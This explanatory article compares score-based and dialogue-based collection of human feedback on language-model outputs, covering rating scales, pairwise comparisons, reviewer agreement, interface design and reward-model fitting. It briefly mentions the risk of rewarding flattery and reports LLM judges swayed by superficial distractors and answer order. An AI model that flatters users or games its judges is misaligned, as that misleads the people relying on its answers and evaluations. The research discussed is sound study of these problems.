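# Collecting human feedback on AI model outputs: numerical scores and dialogue-based judgement

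## What reviewers are asked for, and why

Human feedback on an AI model is a person's judgement of something the model has produced. The model is usually a language model, which receives a prompt (a question or an instruction) and produces a response for a reviewer to judge. The reviewer may be a paid annotator working through a queue of responses or an ordinary user who presses a thumbs-down button.

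Developers ask people to judge responses because they have no formula for a good one. ROUGE, a common automatic measure for summaries, counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written reference, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points to several studies in which it tracked human opinion poorly. People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had such tasks in mind when they set out to train software from human judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

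A developer can use judgements to train the model directly. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods for text generation, describes translation and dialogue researchers who kept only the responses people had marked as good and trained the model to reproduce them. A developer can also train a reward model, a separate model that learns from human judgements to predict how good a response is, as a single number. The reward model can then score far more responses than people could read. Or the developer can use the judgements to rank models without training on them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and pick the better reply at each turn. They converted the share of wins into Elo scores, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead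 means winning about 64% of the time.

The best-known way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and in RLHF the reward comes from the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They showed hired reviewers pairs of summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and trained a reward model to predict the choices. Then they trained the summarising model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Reviewers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries,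 and controlling for length lowered their preference rate by about 5%.

### Form and setting

Anyone who plans a feedback collection makes two choices that are easy to confuse. The first is whether reviewers answer with a number (or a pick from a fixed list) or in words. The second is whether they see the response as a fixed item from a file or during a live conversation with the model. Either kind of answer can be collected in either setting.

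| | Number or fixed choice | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Stored response | A rating from 1 to 7 | A written critique |
| Live conversation | A choice between two replies during a chat | A follow-up message such as "shorter, and cite a source" |

Score-based collection is any design that gives the developer a number or a fixed choice, whatever the setting. Dialogue-based collection is any design in which the reviewer forms or expresses the judgement in a conversation. The two categories overlap, since a choice between two replies during a chat belongs to both. A written critique of a stored response fits neither.

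### One omission, four records

A language model's summary of a painkiller leaflet can read well and contain only true sentences, yet leave out the warning about the maximum daily dose. Faults like this are hard to spot because nothing in the text looks wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted such faults on purpose and called them crucial omissions. In one of their examples, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts is missing that condition, so it deletes every account.

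Stiennon and colleagues had reviewers rate summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Under their coverage rubric, a summary scores 4 if it lacks at least one important piece of information that a reader needs to understand the situation. The leaflet summary would get a 4 for coverage and probably a 7 for coherence. A developer can average such ratings over thousands of summaries and compare one text with another. But the developer can't tell from the 4 that the warning is missing, since a summary that left out what the medicine is for would also get a 4. If the reviewer gives only an overall rating, the developer can't even tell that the fault is an omission. A 4 is also the middle of the scale, which seems high for an omission that could lead to an overdose. *Bridging the Gap* adds that people find it hard to reduce a complex judgement to one number, so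 their scores vary, and that single scores may not distinguish between responses of similar quality.

In a chat, the reviewer can compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers ask a model for help with any text task they liked. At each turn the crowdworkers saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one and continued from there, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. If a reviewer picks a clumsily written reply that includes a dosage warning over a smoother one that omits it, the developer learns which reply the reviewer preferred, but not why. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. The crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

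If both replies omit the warning, the reviewer still picks one, and the developer stores that summary as the winner even though it could harm a patient. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown and may not be correct. The reviewer may also miss the omission. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work.

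In a written critique, the reviewer explains in free text, outside any conversation, what is right or wrong with a response. For the leaflet, it might read "The summary leaves out the maximum daily dose." *Bridging the Gap* contains a similar example, in which a passage on AI's potential and its ethical problems is summarized as "AI can change industries." The summary gets aspect scores of 1 for fluency and 0.7 for relevance, while in the written critique the reviewer notes that it misses the ethical concerns. A reader can use that note to fix the summary, but can't tell from the 0.7 what is missing.

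A developer cannot average a complaint about dosage with a complaint about tone, though, and cannot tell how serious a problem is unless the reviewer says so. Writing a critique is also harder than pressing a button to give a score, which a reviewer can do without knowing what went wrong. In *TAMER*, a method for training software agents by human reward, Knox and Stone (2008) observed that a trainer sometimes knows that the agent did badly but cannot work out why.

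The fourth record is the follow-up message, which is what a user writes after reading the model's response. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looks for feedback in chat logs because asking users for it can disrupt what they are doing. A message such as "shorter, and cite a source" is specific about what the user wants, but it would not reveal the missing warning in the leaflet example. People who ask for a summary often haven't read the original, so the user doesn't know that the warning is missing and asks for an even shorter summary. A developer who treated that message as a complete judgement of the response would train the model to cut more.

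A better-informed user might catch the fault and describe it in more or less detail. Don-Yehiya and colleagues distinguish feedback that explains how to fix an error (for the leaflet, "add the maximum daily dose"), feedback that only points out the problem ("you left out a warning") and feedback that only indicates that something is wrong ("that's not right"). To test whether such feedback helps, they had a language model write it in place of users. The same model and a smaller one then revised the faulty responses, with and without the feedback, and a third model judged the revisions. The larger revising model fixed 95.6% of the planted errors with feedback and 86.3% without. The smaller one fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without, so feedback helped most where the model could not find the fault on its own. The test favoured feedback, because the simulated users always knew what was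 wrong. Liu and colleagues, who worked with real chat logs, found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Even clear feedback may apply only to the person who gave it. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan, but the next person who asks may want bacon. A request for a shorter answer is probably also a personal preference, whereas "You left out the maximum dose" applies to everyone who asks the same question. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the complaints and corrections they found in real conversations, and it classed 47.9% of them as advice that should hold for every future user with the same question. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and marked 86.1% as correct.

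### Why a comparison counts as a score

Comparisons come under scores here because the reviewer, though grading neither response, picks from options that the designer fixed beforehand, and the answer is recorded as a number. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale on which 1 means that response A is much better, 3 is a tie and 5 means that B is much better. The number looks like a rating, but it describes a pair of responses instead of a single one.

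A large set of comparisons also implies a grade for each response. Christiano and colleagues followed a 1952 statistical model by Bradley and Terry in assuming that every item has a hidden value, and that the wider the gap between two items' values, the more likely a person is to choose the higher-valued one. Training a reward model then means finding the values that best fit people's choices. Only the gaps affect the predictions, so adding ten to every value changes nothing, and the scale has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one by shifting the scale until the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A reward model trained on comparisons can therefore score the leaflet summary below a better one, but no score on its scale means "unsafe to hand to a patient".

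Researchers have mostly accepted this limit because comparisons are convenient. Christiano and colleagues found them easier for people to give than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what people prefer. But the developers of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, collected absolute ratings, according to Bai and colleagues.

### Two meanings of "dialogue-based"

The term "dialogue-based" covers two kinds of conversation. In the first, the reviewer talks to the model under judgement, as the crowdworkers of Bai and colleagues did and as anyone who writes a follow-up message does. In the second, the reviewer talks to someone else, perhaps an interviewer or a fellow reviewer, who helps them form or explain a judgement. In this second kind, the response being judged can be a stored one, and the developer may still record a number at the end.

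A user who tells the model that the leaflet's warning is missing has already noticed the gap, but an interviewer may lead a reviewer to notice it by asking, "What would a patient do after reading only this?"

Some evidence suggests that discussing a judgement changes it. Stiennon and colleagues gave their reviewers a shared chat room for difficult comparisons, held office hours and sometimes went through disagreements on video calls. They also measured how often two of the researchers themselves made the same choice. Agreement was about 65% on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% where the researchers had discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have raised agreement by drawing attention to something one person had missed, or because one colleague gave way to another. The researchers had also designed the task, so hired reviewers might not converge in the same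 way.

### Early history

The first experiments with ordinary users turned their reactions into numbers. In 2000 Isbell, Shelton and colleagues released *Cobot*, a software agent, into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and let members reward or punish it for what it did. Members could also "hug" or "spank" it, which the researchers counted as weaker signals. Over five months 254 users supplied 3,171 rewards and punishments. The average reward fell over that time, which the researchers explained partly by satisfied users' tendency to stop giving feedback. In 2008 Knox and Stone built a Tetris-playing program that learned to predict its trainer's rewards and chose the moves with the highest predicted reward, much as later systems would use a reward model. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots by showing contractors pairs of video clips,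 one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. The contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair and judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

*Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) traces learning from words to Wittgenstein's language games and Winograd's work of 1972. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) set up ten kinds of exchange between a question-answering program and a scripted teacher, whose replies ranged from "that's incorrect" to hints and full corrections. The program learned by trying to predict the teacher's next reply, and under some conditions it learned to answer correctly without any reward. Later that year, in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) combined numerical rewards with textual replies, first in a simulator and then with real people on Amazon's Mechanical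 Turk, whose wording varied far more than the script's. In 2019, Hancock and colleagues fine-tuned a deployed chatbot on its own users' messages.

The large chat models that followed learned mainly from fixed choices. Both OpenAI's InstructGPT and the assistant that Bai and colleagues built at Anthropic in 2022 used comparisons. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote to the model in free text throughout each conversation, but the reward model learned from which of two replies they picked.

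## Designing a scoring screen

The designer of a scoring screen has to decide what reviewers see, which answers they may give and how much of each answer to keep. Bai and colleagues made these decisions for the screen Anthropic's crowdworkers used to judge replies in 2022, and Lambert still uses that screen to introduce the subject.

At each turn of the chat, the screen showed two replies, sometimes from the same model and sometimes from two different ones, beside a graded preference scale. According to Lambert, the scale had eight points, four for each reply, so there was no neutral option. The screen also had space for notes and an overall rating of the conversation. The researchers later dropped the weakest preferences and converted the rest to binary labels, which record only which reply was preferred.

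The researchers gave crowdworkers few definitions. They told them that "lying isn't helpful" but otherwise let them decide what counted as helpful, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked one. They chose their regular crowdworkers by reading their conversations, not by measuring whether their judgements agreed with anyone else's, on the theory that someone who writes well and raises interesting subjects is also a good judge. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor.

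### Measuring agreement

Agreement is how often, or how closely, different reviewers give the same judgement of the same item. A plain percentage is hard to interpret, because reviewers who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 pairs of responses. Both pick A 55 times, both pick B 15 times, and they split on the other 30, so their observed agreement is 70%. Each reviewer picked A 70 times. If they had answered independently at that rate, both would have picked A in 49% of the pairs and B in 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If each had picked A half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 70%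 observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.40.

Anthropic's 63% works out at about 0.26 after correcting for chance, if both groups picked each side about equally often. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) reports an average of 0.59 among six trained annotators at Google, who picked the best of five summaries. With five options, random answers match only about 20% of the time, so 0.59 corresponds to roughly 67% raw agreement. This is only slightly above Anthropic's 63%, but it is much harder to reach with five options than with two.

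Kappa suits ratings less well because its basic form treats a 6 against a 7 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 7. The average gap between reviewers is more informative. Neither measure shows that the reviewers are right, since they can all give the leaflet summary a 7 if nobody notices that it lacks the maximum dose.

Asking several people about each item reduces noise but takes more time. According to Gooding and colleagues, reviewers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three raised this to 77%. Stiennon's team still collected about one judgement per item so that they could cover more summaries.

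### Rating or comparison

With ratings, a developer can see that both responses to a prompt are bad, or that one is far better than the other. Ratings also require fewer judgements when there are many responses. Five responses need five ratings, but comparing every pair takes ten comparisons. However, reviewers need a consistent idea of what a 5 means. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives the example of a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare, which is hard to score from 1 to 7 but easier to compare with another such poem. Lambert describes comparisons as the usual choice for training, with ratings sometimes kept as extra information.

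Bansal and colleagues tested whether rating responses individually and comparing them in pairs lead to the same verdicts. They used 500 pairs of responses by Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to instructions from several public collections. Thirteen workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated the 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the pairs and chose the better response or "equal". Four people judged each item, and everyone had the same guidelines on accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers then converted the ratings into verdicts, so that a 5 and a 4 became a win for the first response and two 5s became a tie. For the main analysis, they combined the judgements of three of the four people.

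| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first wins | Comparison: second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first wins | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second wins | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats produced the same verdict in 40.6% of the pairs and different ones in 59.4%, which the researchers call an inconsistency problem. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Only 14% were reversals, in which ratings favoured one response and comparisons the other. Where both formats produced a winner, they agreed about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

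Ratings produced ties in 41% of pairs and comparisons in 31%. Some of the ties came from the way the study worked. About 80% of the human ratings were above 4, and many were 7, so two decent responses often got the same score. When the researchers measured agreement, they averaged three ratings and rounded the result, which created more ties because 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5. The comparison screen also included advice to use the "equal" button sparingly, while the rating screen had no similar advice.

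Different people also worked in the two formats, so part of the 59% is ordinary disagreement between people. To measure that disagreement within comparisons, the researchers checked a fourth reviewer's answer against the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table above by the same rule gives 63.1%, so rating-based verdicts matched comparisons about as well as one reviewer's comparison matched other people's. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the table pools three people on each side and pooled judgements should agree more. Even so, much of the inconsistency would probably have remained if all 26 workers had used one format.

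Bansal and colleagues have better evidence that format itself has an effect. They had GPT-3.5 judge 42,000 pairs of responses in both formats, and its verdicts differed between formats for 58% of pairs. For about 49%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and for 9% the two formats gave opposite winners. Differences between people can't explain this, because the same model judged in both formats. In another test, annotators rated two responses side by side, and the winners implied by these ratings differed from those implied by separate ratings for 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing the other response may therefore matter as much as whether annotators give a score or pick a winner.

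The researchers also asked workers to explain some of their judgements. In one case, a model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling under a long list of rules, and both responses broke the rules. Most people who compared the two chose the second. One of them said it had made a riddle of the question, while the first was boring. People who rated the responses separately checked each against the rules and gave the first a 4 and the second a 2. People seem to have considered which response they liked when comparing, and what was wrong with each when rating. But this is one example, and the paper's abstract describes a different tendency, in which raters reward denser responses and people making comparisons care more about accuracy. A more dependable finding is that the two formats produced opposite preferences mainly when the responses had close ratings. The average gap in ratings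 was 1.28 points where the preferences were opposite and 1.58 where they agreed.

Bansal and colleagues then tested how the choice between ratings and comparisons affects a model. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, all from GPT-3.5 because they had too little human data. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses and the reward model picked the one it scored highest (best-of-64). People judged these picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses, plain Alpaca won 33.9% of the time, the rating-trained reward model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1%. When people gave ratings instead, the rating-trained reward model did better, improving on plain Alpaca by 5 points, while the comparison-trained one improved on it by 4.3.

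So each reward model did better when people judged its picks in the format of its own training data. With human judges, though, the reversal depends on a difference of 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with 553 instructions. It was clearer when GPT-3.5 judged a version with smaller reward models, where the rating-trained one led by 47.7% to 42.0% on ratings but trailed by 43.9% to 47.3% on comparisons. Those models had learned from GPT-3.5's own feedback, so the result is weak evidence about how people judge. It is still a reason to be wary of any evaluation that uses the same format as the training data, and to repeat a sample of it in the other format.

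Two papers from 2025 examine the same question with LLM judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had thirteen language models both score and compare six answers to each of 650 questions. When the answers came from models of very different ability, the most consistent judge, GPT-5-Chat, reached the same verdict in both formats 78% of the time, and the least consistent did so 46% of the time. When one model had written all six answers, GPT-5-Chat's rate was 42%. This fits the finding that human scores and comparisons tend to disagree when two answers are close in quality.

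Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that LLM judges were misled less often when they gave absolute scores than when they compared responses. The researchers added distractors, which are superficial features that LLM judges tend to like but that do not make a response better. The distractors flipped about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of verdicts from absolute scores. A feature that only one response has may stand out more when the two are side by side. Neither paper tested whether people are misled in the same way.

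### Points, ties and labels

A scale with more points can record finer differences if reviewers use the points consistently and the developer keeps them. In Bansal and colleagues' data, one reviewer's rating differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average. Seven points is therefore already about as fine as a single rating can support, and ten would mostly add noise. With fewer points, reviewers answer faster but more responses tie. The extreme case is a thumbs up or down, which Lambert describes as common in live products. It separates bad responses from acceptable ones but gives all acceptable responses the same score.

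For comparisons, the equivalent decision is whether to allow a tie. If ties aren't allowed, reviewers who see no difference have to invent a preference, and the developer can't tell these guesses from real choices. But a tie option also makes it easy for reviewers to avoid hard cases, which may be the ones the developer most wants to know about. Ties are of little use for the standard way of training a reward model, which learns from a winner and a loser, and Bansal and colleagues removed them before training. An evaluation can count a tie as half a win for each side. Arena, a public site for comparing models, offers a tie button.

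Anthropic's scale required crowdworkers to prefer one response, but the researchers treated the weakest preferences as ties and discarded them. This stops people from choosing a tie to avoid thinking and keeps their guesses out of the dataset, but they spend time on judgements that are never used. A team that stores the full-scale ratings can change the cut-off later, even if it trains on binary labels.

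Labels tell reviewers what the points mean. Bansal and colleagues described only the ends of their scale. A 1 meant that the response was useless or could cause real damage, and a 7 meant that the reviewer could not think how to improve it. The leaflet summary without the maximum dose is mostly useful but could do real damage, so one reviewer might give it a 1 and another a 5, and both would be following the guidelines. Describing a point in the middle as well, as Stiennon and colleagues did for a 4 on their coverage scale, leaves less room for such disagreement. But these descriptions take time to write and to learn, and they fit only one kind of task.

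Some indirect evidence supports fixed criteria. Feng and colleagues had LLM judges write a set of criteria once for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced by 16.1% the rate at which verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. Loose instructions may have contributed to Anthropic's 63%, although Bai and colleagues deliberately left the definitions open to gather a range of views. That is a reason to leave definitions open when studying what people in general prefer, but not when checking medical leaflets.

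### One score or several

An overall score is quick and lets the reviewer weigh one quality against another, but it doesn't show how they weighed them. The people who judged the peeling question disagreed partly because some cared about the rules and others about liveliness. Separate scores for accuracy, completeness and style would show this difference.

The case for separating qualities is strongest when they conflict. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness data in different sessions. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two replies. A reward model that had learned mainly one of these qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other, since a flat refusal is harmless but unhelpful, and a clear plan for a bank robbery is helpful but harmful. A single score for both would have made it hard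 for the developers to tell which quality a low score referred to. Because they collected the data separately, they could mix the datasets and train a reward model that handled both qualities.

But every extra question takes time, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts. A common compromise is to ask for an overall judgement plus a few specific checks. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers for InstructGPT gave each response an overall rating from 1 to 7 along with various labels, then ranked all the responses to a prompt on a separate page. For the leaflet, a yes-or-no question about whether the summary states the maximum dose would catch more than another point on the scale.

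### Each turn or the whole conversation

When reviewers judge every turn, the developer gets several judgements from one conversation and knows which reply each one concerns. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted crowdworkers' choices slightly better on the first turn and about equally well on all later ones, so judgements deep into a conversation were about as predictable as those near the start. Lambert says developers more often collect a preference only on the last reply.

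When people judge each turn, the reply they choose also decides where the conversation goes. Anthropic's helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, but its harmlessness conversations got worse because crowdworkers kept continuing from the more harmful reply. The researchers believed this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let people continue from the better reply. Lambert adds that making each turn its own training example will bias the data unless it is done carefully.

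Some faults show only across turns. A model may contradict an earlier reply or fail to account for a nut allergy the user mentioned, even though each reply looks fine beside its alternative. A rating of the whole conversation can reflect such faults, but the developer then has to find the turn that caused them. Adding one rating at the end to four or five turn-by-turn comparisons takes little extra work. Lambert also asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should be the judge at all, given the risk of rewarding flattery, but bringing in someone else at every turn of a live chat is hardly practical.

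### The order of responses

If the new model's response is always on the left and reviewers slightly favor the left, the new model will seem better than it is. Showing the responses in random order prevents this with almost no effort. Reviewers will still favor the left, but this now affects both models equally and only adds noise. If the developer records which response was on the left for each judgement, they can check afterwards whether reviewers picked that side much more than half the time.

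A stricter method is to show each pair in both orders and trust only the verdicts that stay the same. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and recorded a tie whenever its choice flipped. The method doubles the work, and human judges may remember the pair. Feng and colleagues avoided the memory problem by giving the two orders to different people, drawn from 20 graduate-level students who judged answers to 50 questions. The verdicts differed in 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. Because different people judged each order, these figures mix the effect of order with ordinary disagreement and don't measure how often swapping the responses changes one person's mind.

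The effect is clearer in LLM judges and varies widely between models. When the same researchers swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts in 25% of cases, and Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small, older model, did so in 76%.

### Helping reviewers read long responses

All of these choices assume that the reviewer has read the responses, but long responses are demanding to read, and a crowdworker in a hurry will skim them. In the study by Feng and colleagues, graduate students took an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison when the answers differed clearly in quality and 10.4 minutes when they were close.

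Shi and colleagues built a screen called DxHF to make responses easier to compare. GPT-4 splits each response into short claims, each containing one piece of information. The two lists of claims appear side by side, with less relevant claims in paler text and lines connecting claims that cover the same ground. The original responses stay available, and reviewers can switch the lists on or off. If only one of two leaflet summaries gave the maximum dose, no line would connect that claim to the other list, so the omission would be easier to spot. If both summaries left it out, the screen would not reveal the omission.

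The researchers tested DxHF with 160 native English speakers from Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Each person made five comparisons on DxHF and five on a plain screen, in varying order. They picked the right response 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Among the 138 people who were not fully certain of their answers, the gain was 6.4 points. Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF.

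"Right" here means matching the existing label in Anthropic's dataset, which Bai and colleagues had collected on the screen described above. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with those crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so a higher score means that people agreed more with the earlier crowdworkers, not necessarily that they judged better. The study also used only ten pairs of responses, after its researchers had filtered out short responses, pairs of unequal length and topics that need expert knowledge. With so few pairs, a gain of under five points could change if the study were repeated with ten others.

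In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% on the full screen, 65.7% without the connecting lines and 63.0% without the shading, but differences this small mean little in a group of that size. Some participants found the plain screen better for simple questions. One warned that a reviewer who reads only the claims loses the overall impression of the text, and Shi and colleagues consider DxHF a poor fit for judging tone, style or coherence. They also acknowledge that the language model choosing what to highlight could introduce its own bias.

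Agreement can also fall after a redesign. Gooding and colleagues asked their six annotators what bothered them, then built a new screen that let them highlight words and see where else these occurred. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46. But the task had changed too, since annotators now ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked instead of picking one, so the new screen may not have caused the drop. They had also used the old screen for six months, and kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations on the new one. All six wrote that highlighting was useful, but the usage logs showed that one of them had never highlighted a word. The researchers suspected that people may praise a tool to please their employer.

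## Turning scores into a training signal

To train on collected scores, a developer usually fits a reward model first. The developer takes an ordinary language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number, the reward. The developer then adjusts the network until the rewards fit the human judgements. The measure of fit depends on whether the reviewers gave ratings or made comparisons.

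### Fitting ratings

With ratings, the reward model predicts the number that the reviewer gave. The developer first puts all the ratings on one scale, for example by mapping 1–7 onto 0–1, or by subtracting each reviewer's average and dividing by that reviewer's spread. Training then reduces the squared error:

loss = (predicted rating − actual rating)²

If a reviewer gave the leaflet summary a 4, a prediction of 5 has a squared error of 1 and a prediction of 6 has a squared error of 4. When reviewers disagree, the average of their scores is the prediction that minimizes the total squared error. If one reviewer gives the summary a 1 and another gives it a 5, the best prediction is 3, even though neither reviewer gave that score.

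### Fitting comparisons

A comparison gives the reward model no number to predict, so developers usually fit the gap between two rewards with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses, and σ, the logistic function, turns the gap between them into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the reviewer's actual choice:

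loss = −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser)

The loss is 0.69 if the rewards are equal, 0.05 if the winner's reward is higher by 3, and 3.05 if it is lower by 3.

If reviewers compare A with B 100 times and pick A 75 times, the total loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.75, which gives a gap of ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A 60–40 split gives 0.41 and a 90–10 split gives 2.20. If reviewers picked A all 100 times, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would minimize it. Reward models often face this problem because most pairs get a single verdict. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, made only one training pass over their comparisons because a second made the reward model fit the examples too closely.

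The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the gaps between rewards add up. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. Real reviewers may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone, and no set of rewards can reproduce all three preferences. The gap also doesn't show why a vote was split. A 75% preference for A gives a gap of 1.10 whether every reviewer picks A 75% of the time or three quarters of them always pick A and the rest always pick B.

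### A strict reviewer and a lenient one

Comparisons have one clear advantage over ratings. Take two invented reviewers who agree that A is one point better than B but use the scale differently:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 4 | 3 |
| Lenient reviewer | 7 | 6 |

If the strict reviewer rates only A and the lenient one rates only B, A gets a 4 and B gets a 6, and the reward model learns that B is better. More ratings don't help if the imbalance remains. If three strict reviewers and one lenient one rate A, and one strict reviewer and three lenient ones rate B, A averages 4.75 and B still scores higher, at 5.25.

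If each rating is the response's quality q plus the reviewer's personal offset s, the offset cancels when one person judges both responses:

(q_A + s) − (q_B + s) = q_A − q_B

Either reviewer would therefore pick A in a comparison. The difference between two ratings by the same reviewer works equally well. Subtracting each reviewer's average rating also removes the offset, but only if the reviewers received equally good responses. A reviewer who happened to get better responses would have a higher average, so subtracting it would remove some of the real difference in quality. If each reviewer gave only one rating, as in the example, both responses would end up with a score of 0.

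### What comparisons lose

The subtraction removes the absolute level along with the offset. A reviewer who would rate two responses 7 and 6 makes the same choice as one who would rate them 2 and 1. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators a button for saying that neither response was valid, but left those answers out of the dataset.

Rewards from a comparison-trained model are not comparable across prompts. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *KTO* that the rewards can shift by a different amount for each prompt without changing the predicted preferences. In a test by Wang and colleagues, the rewards of their best comparison-trained model ran from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Their rating-trained model mostly stayed within the annotators' scale of 0 to 4, on which 3 meant "mostly helpful". A developer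 can use the rating-trained model to discard every response below 3, but can use the comparison-trained model only to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt.

### How much information one judgement carries

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A binary choice can therefore carry at most 1 bit, and a rating on a 7-point scale at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. A rating reaches that limit only if reviewers use all seven points equally often and never make mistakes. In Bansal and colleagues' data, where about 80% of the human ratings were above 4, the limit drops to about 2.4 bits.

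Errors lower it much further. Suppose one response really is better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and reviewers pick it 75% of the time, whichever it is. One choice then carries

1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bit

If three such reviewers judge independently, their majority vote is right about 84% of the time and carries 0.37 bits of information, so the developer pays for three times the work and gets twice the information. If reviewers were right only 63% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers, each choice would carry about 0.05 bits. These figures are averages, since reviewers make more mistakes on close pairs than on easy ones.

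The same calculation for a rating would need an error rate for every point on the scale. Some of the information in a rating also reflects how strict the reviewer is, which doesn't help the developer. The higher limit for ratings therefore doesn't show that they train a better reward model.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Wang and colleagues, mostly at the chip maker Nvidia, tested this. Annotators hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, rated two responses to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even these three were far apart and the 22% where the average rounded to zero, which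 left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, but removing the disagreements was bound to raise it.

The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. Bansal and colleagues found far more disagreement between the formats, but here the same annotators gave both the ratings and the preferences, with the two responses in front of them. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. The comparisons therefore recorded differences that the five-point scale was too coarse to show.

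The researchers trained several reward models from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a required margin | 91.5 |
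| Comparisons, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

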